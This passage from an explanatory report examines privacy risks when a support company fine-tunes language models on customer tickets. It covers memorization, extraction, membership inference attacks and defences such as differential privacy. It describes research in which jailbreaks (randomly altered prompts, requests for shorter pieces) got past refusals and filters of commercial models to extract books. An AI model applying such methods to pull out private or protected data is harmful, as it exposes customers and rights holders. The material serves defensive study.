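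Classifiers trained on weapons would not have helped either company. The support company can do more with ordinary code, such as taking prices and refund decisions from a database so that nothing the assistant writes changes what a customer pays or receives. Limiting the number and length of messages also makes the assistant much less attractive as a free chatbot.

The choice of model and settings also matters. Cisco's *proprietary problems* tested 15 models with single messages and with longer conversations in which the attacker kept trying. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2% of the time with a single message and 11% of the time in conversations. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 3% and 25%. The success rate of the longer attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on. A support company might well turn reasoning mode off to get faster and cheaper answers, and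 its tenants would have no way of knowing.

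## Training-data leakage: what models memorize and what can be extracted

A jailbreak can make a model give forbidden advice or repeat text from its training data. If the support company fine-tuned its model on old tickets, that text could include a customer's home address.

### Three meanings of leakage

A bank that asks the support company whether its data could "leak into the AI" might be worried about any of three events:

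- The model provider keeps copies of the bank's tickets.
- The provider trains a model on them.
- A model that learned from the tickets reproduces part of one in an answer to a stranger.

Stored copies of data are a conventional SaaS risk. They sit in a database or a log, where access controls protect them and a command can delete them. A contract can limit how long the provider keeps them and forbid training on them, but it can't control what a model reproduces after it has been trained.

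The large providers don't train on business customers' data by default. Since March 2023, OpenAI has trained on API data only if the customer opts in. Anthropic's *API and data retention* rules out training on stored API data without the customer's express permission. As of April 2025, Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* contained a similar promise for paid use, but it didn't cover a developer who tried out real tickets on a free account.

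Providers still store much of this data. OpenAI keeps API prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and it keeps fine-tuning data until the customer deletes it. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which keeps their content out of those logs. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days, but if its safety classifiers flag any, it can keep those for up to two years.

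In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks, such as a jailbreak that tries hundreds of small variations of one prompt, are visible only across many requests. Eligible organizations can now avoid the requirement by keeping the safety data in their own storage. OpenAI kept zero retention for its frontier models. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews an automated system that looks for patterns across requests without giving OpenAI staff access to the content.

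Consumer accounts have weaker terms, which matters if a clerk pastes a ticket into a personal account. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. Even then, if the user rates an answer, the whole conversation may be used for training. Anthropic trains on consumer chats if the user allows it, and may then keep them in de-identified form for up to five years, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. Google trains its models on Gemini app chats while the "Keep Activity" setting is on. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google deletes chats after 18 months by default but keeps those that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

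These promises about training don't help if the support company itself chooses to fine-tune a model. OpenAI promises not to share a customer's custom model with anyone else, but the customer here is the support company, which uses one custom model to answer tickets for the shoe shop, the bank and the clinic.

### Memorization and extraction

A model has memorized a piece of training text if its weights encode that specific text. Extraction means getting the model to output it. When a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage that wasn't in its context, the passage must have come from the weights. Failure to extract a passage doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized it, because there may be no known prompt that brings it out.

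The weights contain no readable copy of the passage. Memorization consists in the model giving unusually high probabilities to the right tokens in the right order. After a prompt *x*, the probability that the model writes the tokens y₁ to yₙ is the product of the probabilities of each next token:

P(y₁…yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

Suppose an old ticket contained the words "please deliver to", followed by an address four tokens long. If the fine-tuned model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, it completes the address correctly 32% of the time. A model that wasn't trained on the ticket might give each token a probability of 1%, in which case it would complete the address correctly once in 100 million attempts on average.

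### The standard test

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to measure extraction. A tester takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and has it continue by picking the most probable token at every step. The passage counts as extracted if the 50 tokens the model generates, about 37 words, match the remaining 50 exactly.

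This test gives only a yes or no, and it can miss passages that a real product would reproduce. If the model ranks the correct token second at even one point, the test misses the passage every time, but a product that samples tokens at random might still output it once in three tries.

The probabilistic form of the test measures how often that would happen. The tester runs the true passage through the model once, reads off the probability of each of the 50 target tokens and multiplies them. The model doesn't have to generate anything. The result depends very strongly on the probability per token:

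| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 | Average tries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 2 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 |
| 87.1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 10^15 | about 10^15 |

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the model has at least a 0.1% chance of producing it on a given try. For one sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, the chance was 35% in Llama 1 30B, an early model that Meta released for download.

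### What makes a model memorize

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) found that models reproduce more of their training text when the model is larger, when the text occurs more often in the training data, and when the prompt includes more of the passage that preceded the text. The relationships were roughly logarithmic, so going from 10 copies to 100 had about as much effect as going from 100 to 1,000.

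Fine-tuning on tickets creates repetition even if the company has no duplicate files. A company with a small training set usually trains on it several times, and each pass raises the probabilities of the same tokens again. Email adds more copies, because every reply may quote the whole conversation below it. If a customer writes eight times in one thread, the address in their signature could appear dozens of times. Five passes over the data would then show it to the model well over a hundred times.

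Developers often stop fine-tuning when the model's predictions on unseen tickets no longer improve. This limits the number of passes over the training data, but a model can memorize rare details before then.

### Whole books from commercial models

Cooper and colleagues tested 14 downloadable models on 200 books. Most models had memorized little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was an exception for a few titles and had memorized nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel.

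Commercial products have refusal training and filters that might keep memorized text from users. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested these safeguards in *Extracting books from production language models*, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue word for word. Gemini and Grok complied. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers randomly changed the spelling and formatting of the request until one version worked, for up to 10,000 tries. Once a model complied, they repeatedly asked it to continue without giving it any more of the book.

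The score counts only long matches between a book and a model's output. A program finds runs of words that appear in both in the same order, and joins runs separated by a few differing words. It then discards every joined passage with fewer than 100 matching words, and divides the number of remaining matched words by the number of words in the book. If a model reproduced passages of 3,000 and 500 words from a 10,000-word book, along with many ten-word fragments, it would score 35%.

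These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Cost of the continuation stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

This book was an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tried 13 books that were old enough to be in the training data, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less of the book. Extraction failed at the first stage on all four models for one romance novel, *The Duchess War*. It also failed at that stage for a novel from July 2025, which they included as a check because it came out after the models' training data ended.

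A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 4% from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* from Grok 3 was about 3,700. GPT-4.1's score understates what it had memorized. It refused to continue after the first chapter, but the researchers extracted more text when they restarted at each chapter and retried refused requests. They warn against ranking the models by these results because they tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly report a single run.

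The web contains far more copies and quotations of Harry Potter than of any ordinary support ticket, so the 95.8% figure doesn't show how much of a ticket archive an attacker could extract. The safeguard failures do apply to SaaS. Four commercial products output long passages of memorized text despite their safeguards, two of them without a jailbreak. All four models now have successors. The researchers told the providers in September 2025, and the method still worked on some of the systems 90 days later.

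### Memorization or a good guess?

A model can also correctly complete text that was not in its training data. After "We are sorry for the delay and thank you for your", nearly any model will write "patience". A tester who checks only training text would count such predictable completions as leaks.

*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by running the same test on similar text that the model can't have trained on. The study used OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, and compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the model's December 2023 cutoff with 5,000 from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to produce the next 10 or the next 50.

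| Length to reproduce | Success on training passages | False positive rate, from new passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

In the 10-token test, the false positive rate is about 24% of the success rate on training passages. About a quarter of the matches on those passages were therefore probably guesses, though the comparison can't identify which ones. Without the comparison, an experiment would have counted every match as an extraction. Guessing is much less of a problem in the 50-token test, where the only apparent false positive was a passage that turned out to be in the training data.

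The support company could run a similar check by withholding some tickets from fine-tuning. It would compute the probability that the model gives to a suspect passage, do the same for N withheld passages of the same kind and length, and calculate:

p = (1 + number of withheld passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If 4 of 999 withheld passages score at least as high, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A model that hadn't memorized the passage would give it such a high score at most 0.5% of the time. The withheld tickets have to be comparable, because if they quote threads in the training set, they will score too high and hide real memorization.

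A short match can be good evidence of memorization if the text is random enough, as some personal data is. A phone number may be well under 50 tokens, but general knowledge of English doesn't help a model guess its digits. In a matched comparison, the model would almost never complete the withheld numbers correctly.

The tester also has to know what was in the context because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, a model asked to repeat a sentence does so equally well whether or not it trained on that sentence. If the support assistant's answer contains another customer's address, the address may have come from a search that wasn't limited to the current customer's tenant rather than from the model's weights.

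Cooper and colleagues also found that models memorize far more than anyone could extract. They compared the probabilities Llama 3.1 70B gives to passages from *The Da Vinci Code* with those it gives to passages from a newer book by the same author, which it can't have seen. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of the older book, but an attacker who made 100,000 tries per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of it word for word. Some memorized passages had probabilities near 10^-21, so extracting one at a thousand tries a second would probably take longer than the age of the universe.

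The 12.3% matters to an attacker, while the 68.5% matters when someone asks the company to delete their data, because the weights still encode text that nobody could realistically extract.

### Personal data in fine-tuned models

The measurements closest to the support company's case come from small, older models. For *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini and colleagues trained a language model on emails from the energy company Enron, some of which contained credit card and social security numbers. They recovered three of these numbers from the model in under an hour.

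*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas et al., 2023) tested versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned on court cases, health-related reviews and the Enron emails. Its attacks extracted up to ten times as many names and other personal details as earlier methods. When the models were fine-tuned with differential privacy, which adds noise during training, about 3% of the personal details still leaked. The results show that fine-tuning on ordinary business text can expose personal details, but GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so these figures don't predict the rate for a modern model.

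A company can measure its own risk with a method from *The Secret Sharer*. It adds invented secrets, called canaries, to the training data and checks how well the model has learned them. Suppose a fake ticket contains a random six-digit code. After training, the company ranks all one million possible codes by the probability the model gives them, and calculates the canary's exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank of the true code)

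If the true code ranks first, the exposure is about 20, the maximum, and an attacker who searches for the most probable code will find it. If it ranks 500,000th, the exposure is 1, about what chance would produce. The company can plant some canaries once and others ten times to find out how often a string can repeat before the model memorizes it. The result applies only to the data, number of training passes and model tested, so the company has to repeat the test when any of these changes.

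Fine-tuning can also make a model output text it memorized in its original training, because it can weaken a chatbot's tendency to refuse or paraphrase. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, considers this well established and cites an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT and extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. Text leaked from a fine-tuned model may therefore come from the original training data rather than the company's own tickets.

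The size of this effect is in dispute. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* fine-tuned commercial models on novels and reported that they could then reproduce as much as 85–90% of other copyrighted books. Cooper argues that this figure is invalid. The study counted matches of only five words, pooled 100 outputs for every excerpt, and gave the models detailed summaries that sometimes contained phrases from the book. It didn't run the same procedure on books the models had never seen. Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, of hundreds of words, are real extraction. The same questions about match length, prompts and controls apply to vendors' and critics' claims about leakage from fine-tuned models.

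### Compared with a database leak

Suppose a query is missing its tenant condition, which lets the bank's clerk open a clinic patient's ticket. The support company can correct the query and test that the same request now fails. Its logs show which tickets the clerk opened, so it knows whom to notify.

Suppose that the fine-tuned model writes the patient's address in an answer to the clerk. The weights have no row for the company to delete, and no log shows access to the old ticket, because the model didn't access it when answering. The company can only search its records of past answers for the address, and it can't do that if it has chosen zero retention at the provider and keeps no answers itself. Keeping answers allows this search but creates another store of personal data to protect.

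The company also has no equivalent of a patch. It can block the prompt that produced the address, but a different prompt may still produce it. If the model's weights are available for download, the company can't recall copies others have already made.

Deleting the original ticket has no effect on the model either. Anthropic tells its consumer users that if they delete a chat, the company won't use it to train future models, but the chat remains in training runs already in progress and in models already trained.

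In other respects a database leak is worse, because the attacker gets every record, complete and correct. Questioning a model produces only fragments, which the attacker has to separate from plausible inventions. When Ahmed and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to continue *A Game of Thrones*, it wrote scenes with the right characters and a similar plot, but by their measure none of the text was extracted. An attacker without the original tickets often couldn't tell a real address from one that the model made up. A stolen backup is therefore the bigger danger for most of the shoe shop's customers, though a single correct sentence about a named patient could be serious for the clinic.

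### Cleaning the training data

The most reliable protection is to leave personal data out of training. The support company's model can learn to answer complaints from tickets in which a program has replaced names, addresses and order numbers with placeholders. The assistant can retrieve a real address when necessary from the customer's record, where permissions and deletion work. Model developers do some of this too. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?* describes tools that filter or obscure sensitive data. Such programs miss some personal data, especially details that identify someone only in combination, such as a rare illness and a small town.

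Removing duplicates from the training data reduces the risk that the remaining text will leak. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence that occurred more than 60,000 times in a widely used dataset. Models they trained on a deduplicated dataset output memorized text about a tenth as often. The support company should remove quoted replies and repeated signatures as well as identical tickets. It should also limit the number of training passes, because extra passes reintroduce some of the repetition. A record that occurs only once can still leak, though it is less likely to.

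### Output filters

A filter can compare the model's answer with a list of protected text and block any match, but it can miss the same information in a different form. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito et al., 2022) describes a filter that blocked every word-for-word copy of training text. It reports that, with simple changes of style, the model could still output slightly altered passages that didn't match the list but revealed its content.

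Filters on commercial products failed in a similar way. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes stopped returning text, with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, but Ahmed and colleagues got it to continue by changing its settings and rewording the request. Asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet for shorter pieces was enough to avoid refusals.

The support company can write a stricter rule because it knows whom each answer is for. A program can find every email address, phone number and postcode in a draft and block the draft unless each one appears in the current ticket or that customer's record. This needs no list of secrets, and it also catches addresses that came from a faulty search. It would block some harmless answers, such as one that mentions a courier's phone number, until the company adds those numbers to an approved list. It can't recognise a patient's medical history in ordinary prose.

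### Unlearning

Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. A simple version trains the model further to make the unwanted text less probable, while also training it on other examples to preserve its general ability. This takes much less computation than retraining a large model.

However, a method can make an output less likely without removing the underlying information from the model, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al., 2024) points out. Deeb and Roger tested for this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They applied unlearning to a set of facts, then fine-tuned the model on some of them. Its accuracy on the rest returned to 88% of the original level, which showed that the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

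If attackers can only send prompts, unlearning may be enough to keep an address out of ordinary answers. It protects poorly against attackers who can download or fine-tune the model, and it is weak support for a company's promise that it has deleted someone's data. Failed extraction attempts don't prove deletion either. If unlearning cuts the probability of an address from 32% to one in a million, a short test will find nothing, even though the model still ranks that address far above a random one. A better test compares how the model responds to the deleted ticket with how it responds to tickets withheld from training.

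### Retraining

Retraining the model without the ticket removes it, as long as no copy remains elsewhere in the data. For the developer of a large model, repeating all of the training for one person's request would be far too expensive. The support company can instead return to the original model, which was never trained on the tickets, and repeat only the fine-tuning. It could process deletion requests in monthly batches, provided it has kept the original model and a record of which tickets went into each version. Until the next version is ready, the old one still contains the data.

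Regulators and courts can also force a company to delete a model and start again. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues point out that copyright law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing copies, and that a court could apply this to a model that has memorized protected books.

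The support company can make deletion easier by fine-tuning a separate adapter for each tenant instead of one model on all tenants' tickets. An adapter is a small set of additional weights, and training it leaves the main weights unchanged. The company's software loads the bank's adapter only for the bank's tickets, so nothing learned from the clinic's tickets can reach the bank. When a tenant leaves, the company deletes that tenant's adapter. To remove one patient's ticket, it still has to retrain the clinic's adapter, but not the other tenants' adapters. However, each adapter learns from fewer examples, and a small tenant may not have enough tickets to make one worthwhile.

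## Membership inference: telling whether a record was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record, or a good guess at it, tries to find out whether the model trained on it. Extraction instead gets the model to output a record the attacker doesn't have. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes membership inference as the most general form of data leakage. It requires only that the model respond to the record a little differently than it would if it hadn't trained on it, even if the model never reproduces any text.

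### When a yes does harm

Revealing that a person's record was in the training data does harm when that fact is sensitive. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a model trained on the records of patients with one disease. Anyone who can show that a person's record was used learns that the person has the disease.

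Suppose the clinic treats only addiction and the support company fine-tuned a model on its tickets. Someone finds an unaddressed draft message on a shared computer. If the model trained on that text, the writer sent it to the clinic and is probably a patient. Tickets with a fixed form are even easier to test. If every appointment request uses the same sentence with only the name and date of birth changed, an attacker can write out the request for anyone whose date of birth they know and test whether the model trained on it.

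A model can also reveal things about people who weren't in its training data. If it has learned that a certain symptom usually points to a certain illness, anyone can use that to infer the illness of a neighbour who has the symptom. Shokri and colleagues exclude this kind of inference because no useful model could prevent it. Membership inference concerns only the extra risk to people when a company trains on their records.

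The closest flaw in conventional SaaS is a login page that shows "wrong password" for a registered address and "no such account" for any other. Anyone can find out whether a colleague is a customer by typing in the colleague's address. A programmer fixes this by showing the same message in both cases. A model has no such fix, because training works by making the training text more probable, and the developer can only reduce the resulting difference in probability between that text and other text.

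### Imitating the target

The attacker can't inspect the target's training data, so in Shokri and colleagues' method, they train "shadow models" that imitate the target. Because the attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, they can compare its outputs for those records with its outputs for others. The attacker then trains another model to tell the two sets of outputs apart and applies it to the target's outputs.

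Shokri and colleagues tried membership inference on classifiers (models that sort records into categories) they built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. For models trained on 10,000 retail records, the attack's median accuracy was 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. On hospital discharge records, it was over 70%.

With a language model, the simplest signal is the loss, which is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of a text. A low loss means the model predicted the text well. An attacker could flag every text whose loss is below some threshold, but stock phrases have a low loss in any model, while a patient's account of a rare illness may have a high loss even in a model that trained on it. The attacker therefore needs to know what the loss would have been if the model had not trained on the text.

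### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, estimate exactly that. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, would test one ticket as follows:

1. The attacker gathers similar tickets and trains many reference models on random samples of them. Half of the models train on the ticket in question and half don't.
2. The attacker runs the ticket through every reference model and records its loss, which gives one set of losses "with" the ticket and another "without" it.
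3. The attacker fits a bell curve to each set.
4. The attacker measures the ticket's loss in the target model.
5. The attacker divides the height of the "with" curve at that loss by the height of the "without" curve:

Λ = p(loss | trained with the ticket) / p(loss | trained without it)

Suppose the losses average 2.0 with the ticket and 2.6 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the target's loss is 2.1, Λ is about 20, so this loss is about 20 times as likely from a model that trained on the ticket as from one that didn't. For a blander ticket, with averages of 1.5 with it and 1.6 without it, a loss of 2.1 would not be a sign of membership. The attacker reports that a ticket was in the training data when Λ exceeds a chosen threshold.

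For classifiers, Carlini and colleagues first convert the model's confidence p into log(p/(1 − p)), which fits a bell curve better than the loss does. They used 256 reference models in most tests, though going beyond 64 helped little. The attacker can reuse the same models for every record if each record is in half of the training sets. A version that needs less computation trains only models without the record, so the attacker can do all the training in advance. It found at most 20% fewer members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

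### Why an average score misleads

An attack's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. Carlini and colleagues argue that testers should report the TPR at a very low FPR, such as 0.1%, because a privacy attack does damage when the attacker can be confident that a particular person's record was in the training data.

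"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" uses two hypothetical attacks to show how average accuracy can hide the risk. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about the rest. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first exposes some users, while the second is useless.

The simple loss threshold has the same problem in practice. On an image classifier, it was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the method ranks as the most likely members, only 48% were members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members, while LiRA found 8.4% of them.

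An attack's average success rate also doesn't reflect the risk to each record. Carlini and colleagues added unusual images to a training set, including some with deliberately wrong labels, and found them much easier to detect than typical ones. At the clinic, the patient with the most unusual case is probably the most exposed, even if an attack does badly on the tickets as a whole.

Many studies nevertheless report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

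### How much to trust a yes

Even a low FPR doesn't settle how often a flagged person is really a member. That also depends on π, the share of members among the people the attacker tests:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Take an attack with a TPR of 5% at an FPR of 0.1%, and 10,000 candidates:

| Members among the candidates | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
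| 5,000 | 250 | 5 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 9 | 85% |
| 100 | 5 | 9.9 | 34% |

Someone who has a draft message and already suspects where it was sent is near the top of the table. An employer who tests the whole staff against the clinic's model is near the bottom, and about two of every three people flagged would never have written to the clinic. A flag is weak proof, but it can still do harm, because it raises the probability that a person wrote to the clinic from 1% to 34%, and an employer might act on it even when it is wrong.

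Most published tests use equal numbers of members and non-members, and often set the threshold with the help of the target's own training data, which a real attacker doesn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, removed both advantages. They attacked an image classifier trained with standard measures against overfitting, the tendency to fit the training examples better than new ones. They set the threshold using reference models and aimed for a false positive rate of 0.001%, but the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied widely between targets. Precision averaged 91% when one candidate in ten was a member and 67% when one in a hundred was. Repeated runs of the attack also flagged quite different records.

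### Language models before fine-tuning

In the first broad tests on large language models, membership inference attacks did little better than guessing. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion weights and public training data. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except code from GitHub.

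Duan and colleagues give two main reasons. First, developers pre-train on an enormous amount of text and usually go through it about once, so a single document has little effect. Second, ordinary text outside the training data overlaps with text inside it, which blurs the line between members and non-members. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training data also occurred in it. When the researchers changed a tiny fraction of the tokens in a training text, the attacks also classified it as a non-member with high confidence. An attacker who misremembers a few words of a ticket may therefore wrongly conclude that it was not in the training data.

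Earlier studies had reported an AUC of around 0.8, but many of their tests were flawed. Since few developers publish their training data, the researchers took members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it. Texts from different years mention different events and names, so a program that counts words can separate them without using the model. Differences in style cause the same problem. If the support company tested its model with the clinic's tickets as members and the shoe shop's as non-members, the attack could score well by recognising medical vocabulary. A sound test randomly splits one set of texts into members and non-members before training.

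These results did not show whether membership inference was hopeless on language models or the attacks were too weak. LiRA is a stronger attack, but it requires the attacker to train many language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000, the largest with a billion weights, to test it in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. LiRA did clearly better than guessing, but for models trained in the usual way, with one pass over an amount of text suited to their size, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to just under 0.70.

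Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest for one model, 713 were in the training data, a precision of 71% when half of all candidates were in that data. If only one candidate in a hundred had been, precision would have been about 2%. An attacker is unlikely to pay to train 128 reference models for that, and frontier models are far larger and more expensive to imitate.

The attack worked better when training data was repeated. Hayes and colleagues compared a small model trained for one pass on a full dataset with one trained for two passes on half of it, which kept the total amount of text the same. The attack's AUC was 0.62 for the first and 0.74 for the second. For another model, the AUC rose from 0.57 after one pass to 0.80 after ten. Texts that appeared late in training were also easier to detect.

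Records that were easy to detect as members were still hard to extract. Even for the most extractable of the 713 members, a 90% chance of success would have required about 230,000 attempts. A vendor that has tested only for extraction therefore can't rule out membership inference.

Weak membership signals can add up over many documents. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) found that attacks on single sentences from scientific papers were no better than chance against a Pythia model, but that the AUC reached 0.94 for collections of 500 papers. The method failed on some other kinds of text, such as GitHub code. Where it works, it is more useful to the owner of an archive than to someone investigating one patient. The bank, for instance, might use it to check a vendor's promise not to train on its tickets, if it has comparable tickets that the vendor never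 received.

### Fine-tuned models are far more exposed

Membership inference is easier against fine-tuned models than pre-trained ones, because the fine-tuning dataset is small and companies often train on it several times. The attacker can also compare the fine-tuned model with the original, which is often public.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this and needs no training. The attack runs a text once through each of the two models and considers only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top guess for the next token is wrong. At those positions, it adds up the increases in the correct token's log-probability since fine-tuning and divides by the sum of the decreases. A high ratio suggests that the text was in the fine-tuning data.

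A model's wrong guesses help show whether a record was in its training data, because training corrects them most strongly. Each update raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A token at 95% gets a push of 0.05, and a token at 5% gets 0.95. Text outside the training data gets no such direct push.

The attack's success depended heavily on the training method. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains only an adapter. These are the results on one collection of news articles:

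| Model | TPR at 1% FPR, full fine-tuning | TPR at 1% FPR, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

For the fully fine-tuned Llama 2, the attack still found 98.1% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. At that rate, about 91% of flagged records would be members even if only one candidate in a hundred were a member. In a separate test on GPT-2 XL, the TPR at 1% FPR was already 54% after one pass and 90% after three.

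Results vary with the text and the attack. On another news collection, the same attack found 39% of members in a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 and 47% in a Llama 2 trained with LoRA. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares the fine-tuned model's loss with a reference model's over many short stretches of text and counts how often the fine-tuned model's loss is lower. Across eleven datasets, this method found an average of 14.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier method. A company therefore can't estimate its own risk from a published result, but the risk is clearly much greater than for pre-training data.

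Both attacks need the probability of every token in the candidate text. An attacker can compute the probabilities after downloading or stealing the weights, and some model servers return them on request. The support assistant shows its users only finished text, which blocks these attacks in their published form. Some attacks on classifiers use only the final answer and are about as accurate on average, but Carlini and colleagues left open whether they work at a low false positive rate.

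### Routing data as another source

Operational logs can strengthen the attack. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through a few of the model's many subnetworks, called experts. Operators may log these choices to balance the load or find faults. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Routing Reveals Membership* that these logs also help reveal which records were in the fine-tuning data.

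The attacker fine-tunes shadow models on similar text and trains a classifier on about a dozen known signals from the models' outputs. Across three models and three kinds of text, the classifier found 67% to 94% of the training records from output signals alone, at a 1% false positive rate. Adding routing data raised this by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and text. Knowing only which experts the router chose helped about as much as knowing the exact probabilities. Adding noise to the routing logs removed the extra leakage only to the extent that it made the logs less accurate, so a company does better to restrict access to them as it would to customer data.

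The LoRA result may be more worrying for the support company. Tan and colleagues tested LoRA in one setting, where they identified 92% of members from output signals alone, slightly more than with full fine-tuning. In their main tests, Ilić and colleagues identified at most 47% with LoRA, and often far less. The studies used different models and data, and Tan's attacker had shadow models and many more signals. Ilić and colleagues tested only one LoRA configuration. LoRA may still help, but a company shouldn't rely on it without testing its own model.

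### Cheaper defences

Measures against overfitting reduce the risk and can also improve the model. On one image dataset, Jebreel and Sánchez cut the LiRA attack's true-positive rate, at a 0.1% false-positive rate, from 10.3% to 2.7% with standard techniques such as varying the training images. Starting from a pre-trained model cut it further, to 0.5%, and raised accuracy from 94% to 97%. This is consistent with the high exposure of fine-tuned language models, because the pre-trained model is being compared with one trained from scratch on the same small dataset.

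They also suggest a quick check that involves no attack: divide the model's loss on new data by its loss on the training data. On the same image dataset, the protective measures lowered this ratio from 71 to below 2. The support company can calculate the ratio using tickets withheld from training, but because it compares average losses, a few unusual tickets could still stand out.

Replacing names with placeholders helps less against membership inference than against extraction, because an attacker who has the original ticket can make the same replacements and test the result.

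### Differential privacy

Only differential privacy, a property of the training procedure, sets a mathematical limit on membership inference. A procedure is differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set of possible outcomes, the probability that training on the first dataset gives an outcome in that set is at most e^ε times the probability for the second, plus δ. The number ε measures how much one record can affect these probabilities, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

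"The attacker says yes" is one such set of outcomes. Its probability is the TPR if the record was in the data and the FPR if it wasn't, so for every possible attack:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The table leaves out δ:

| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0027% |
| 8 | No limit (the formula gives 2,981%) | 3.0% |

With ε = 1, if one candidate in a hundred is a member, any attack that labels a record a member is right at most about 2.7% of the time. With ε = 8, the formula sets no limit on the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, though it still restricts an attacker who needs near certainty. Real attacks may also fall well short of the limit. Carlini and colleagues had preliminary evidence that even guarantees too weak to be meaningful in theory might stop LiRA at low false positive rates. Still, a vendor that advertises "differential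 privacy" without stating ε has guaranteed very little.

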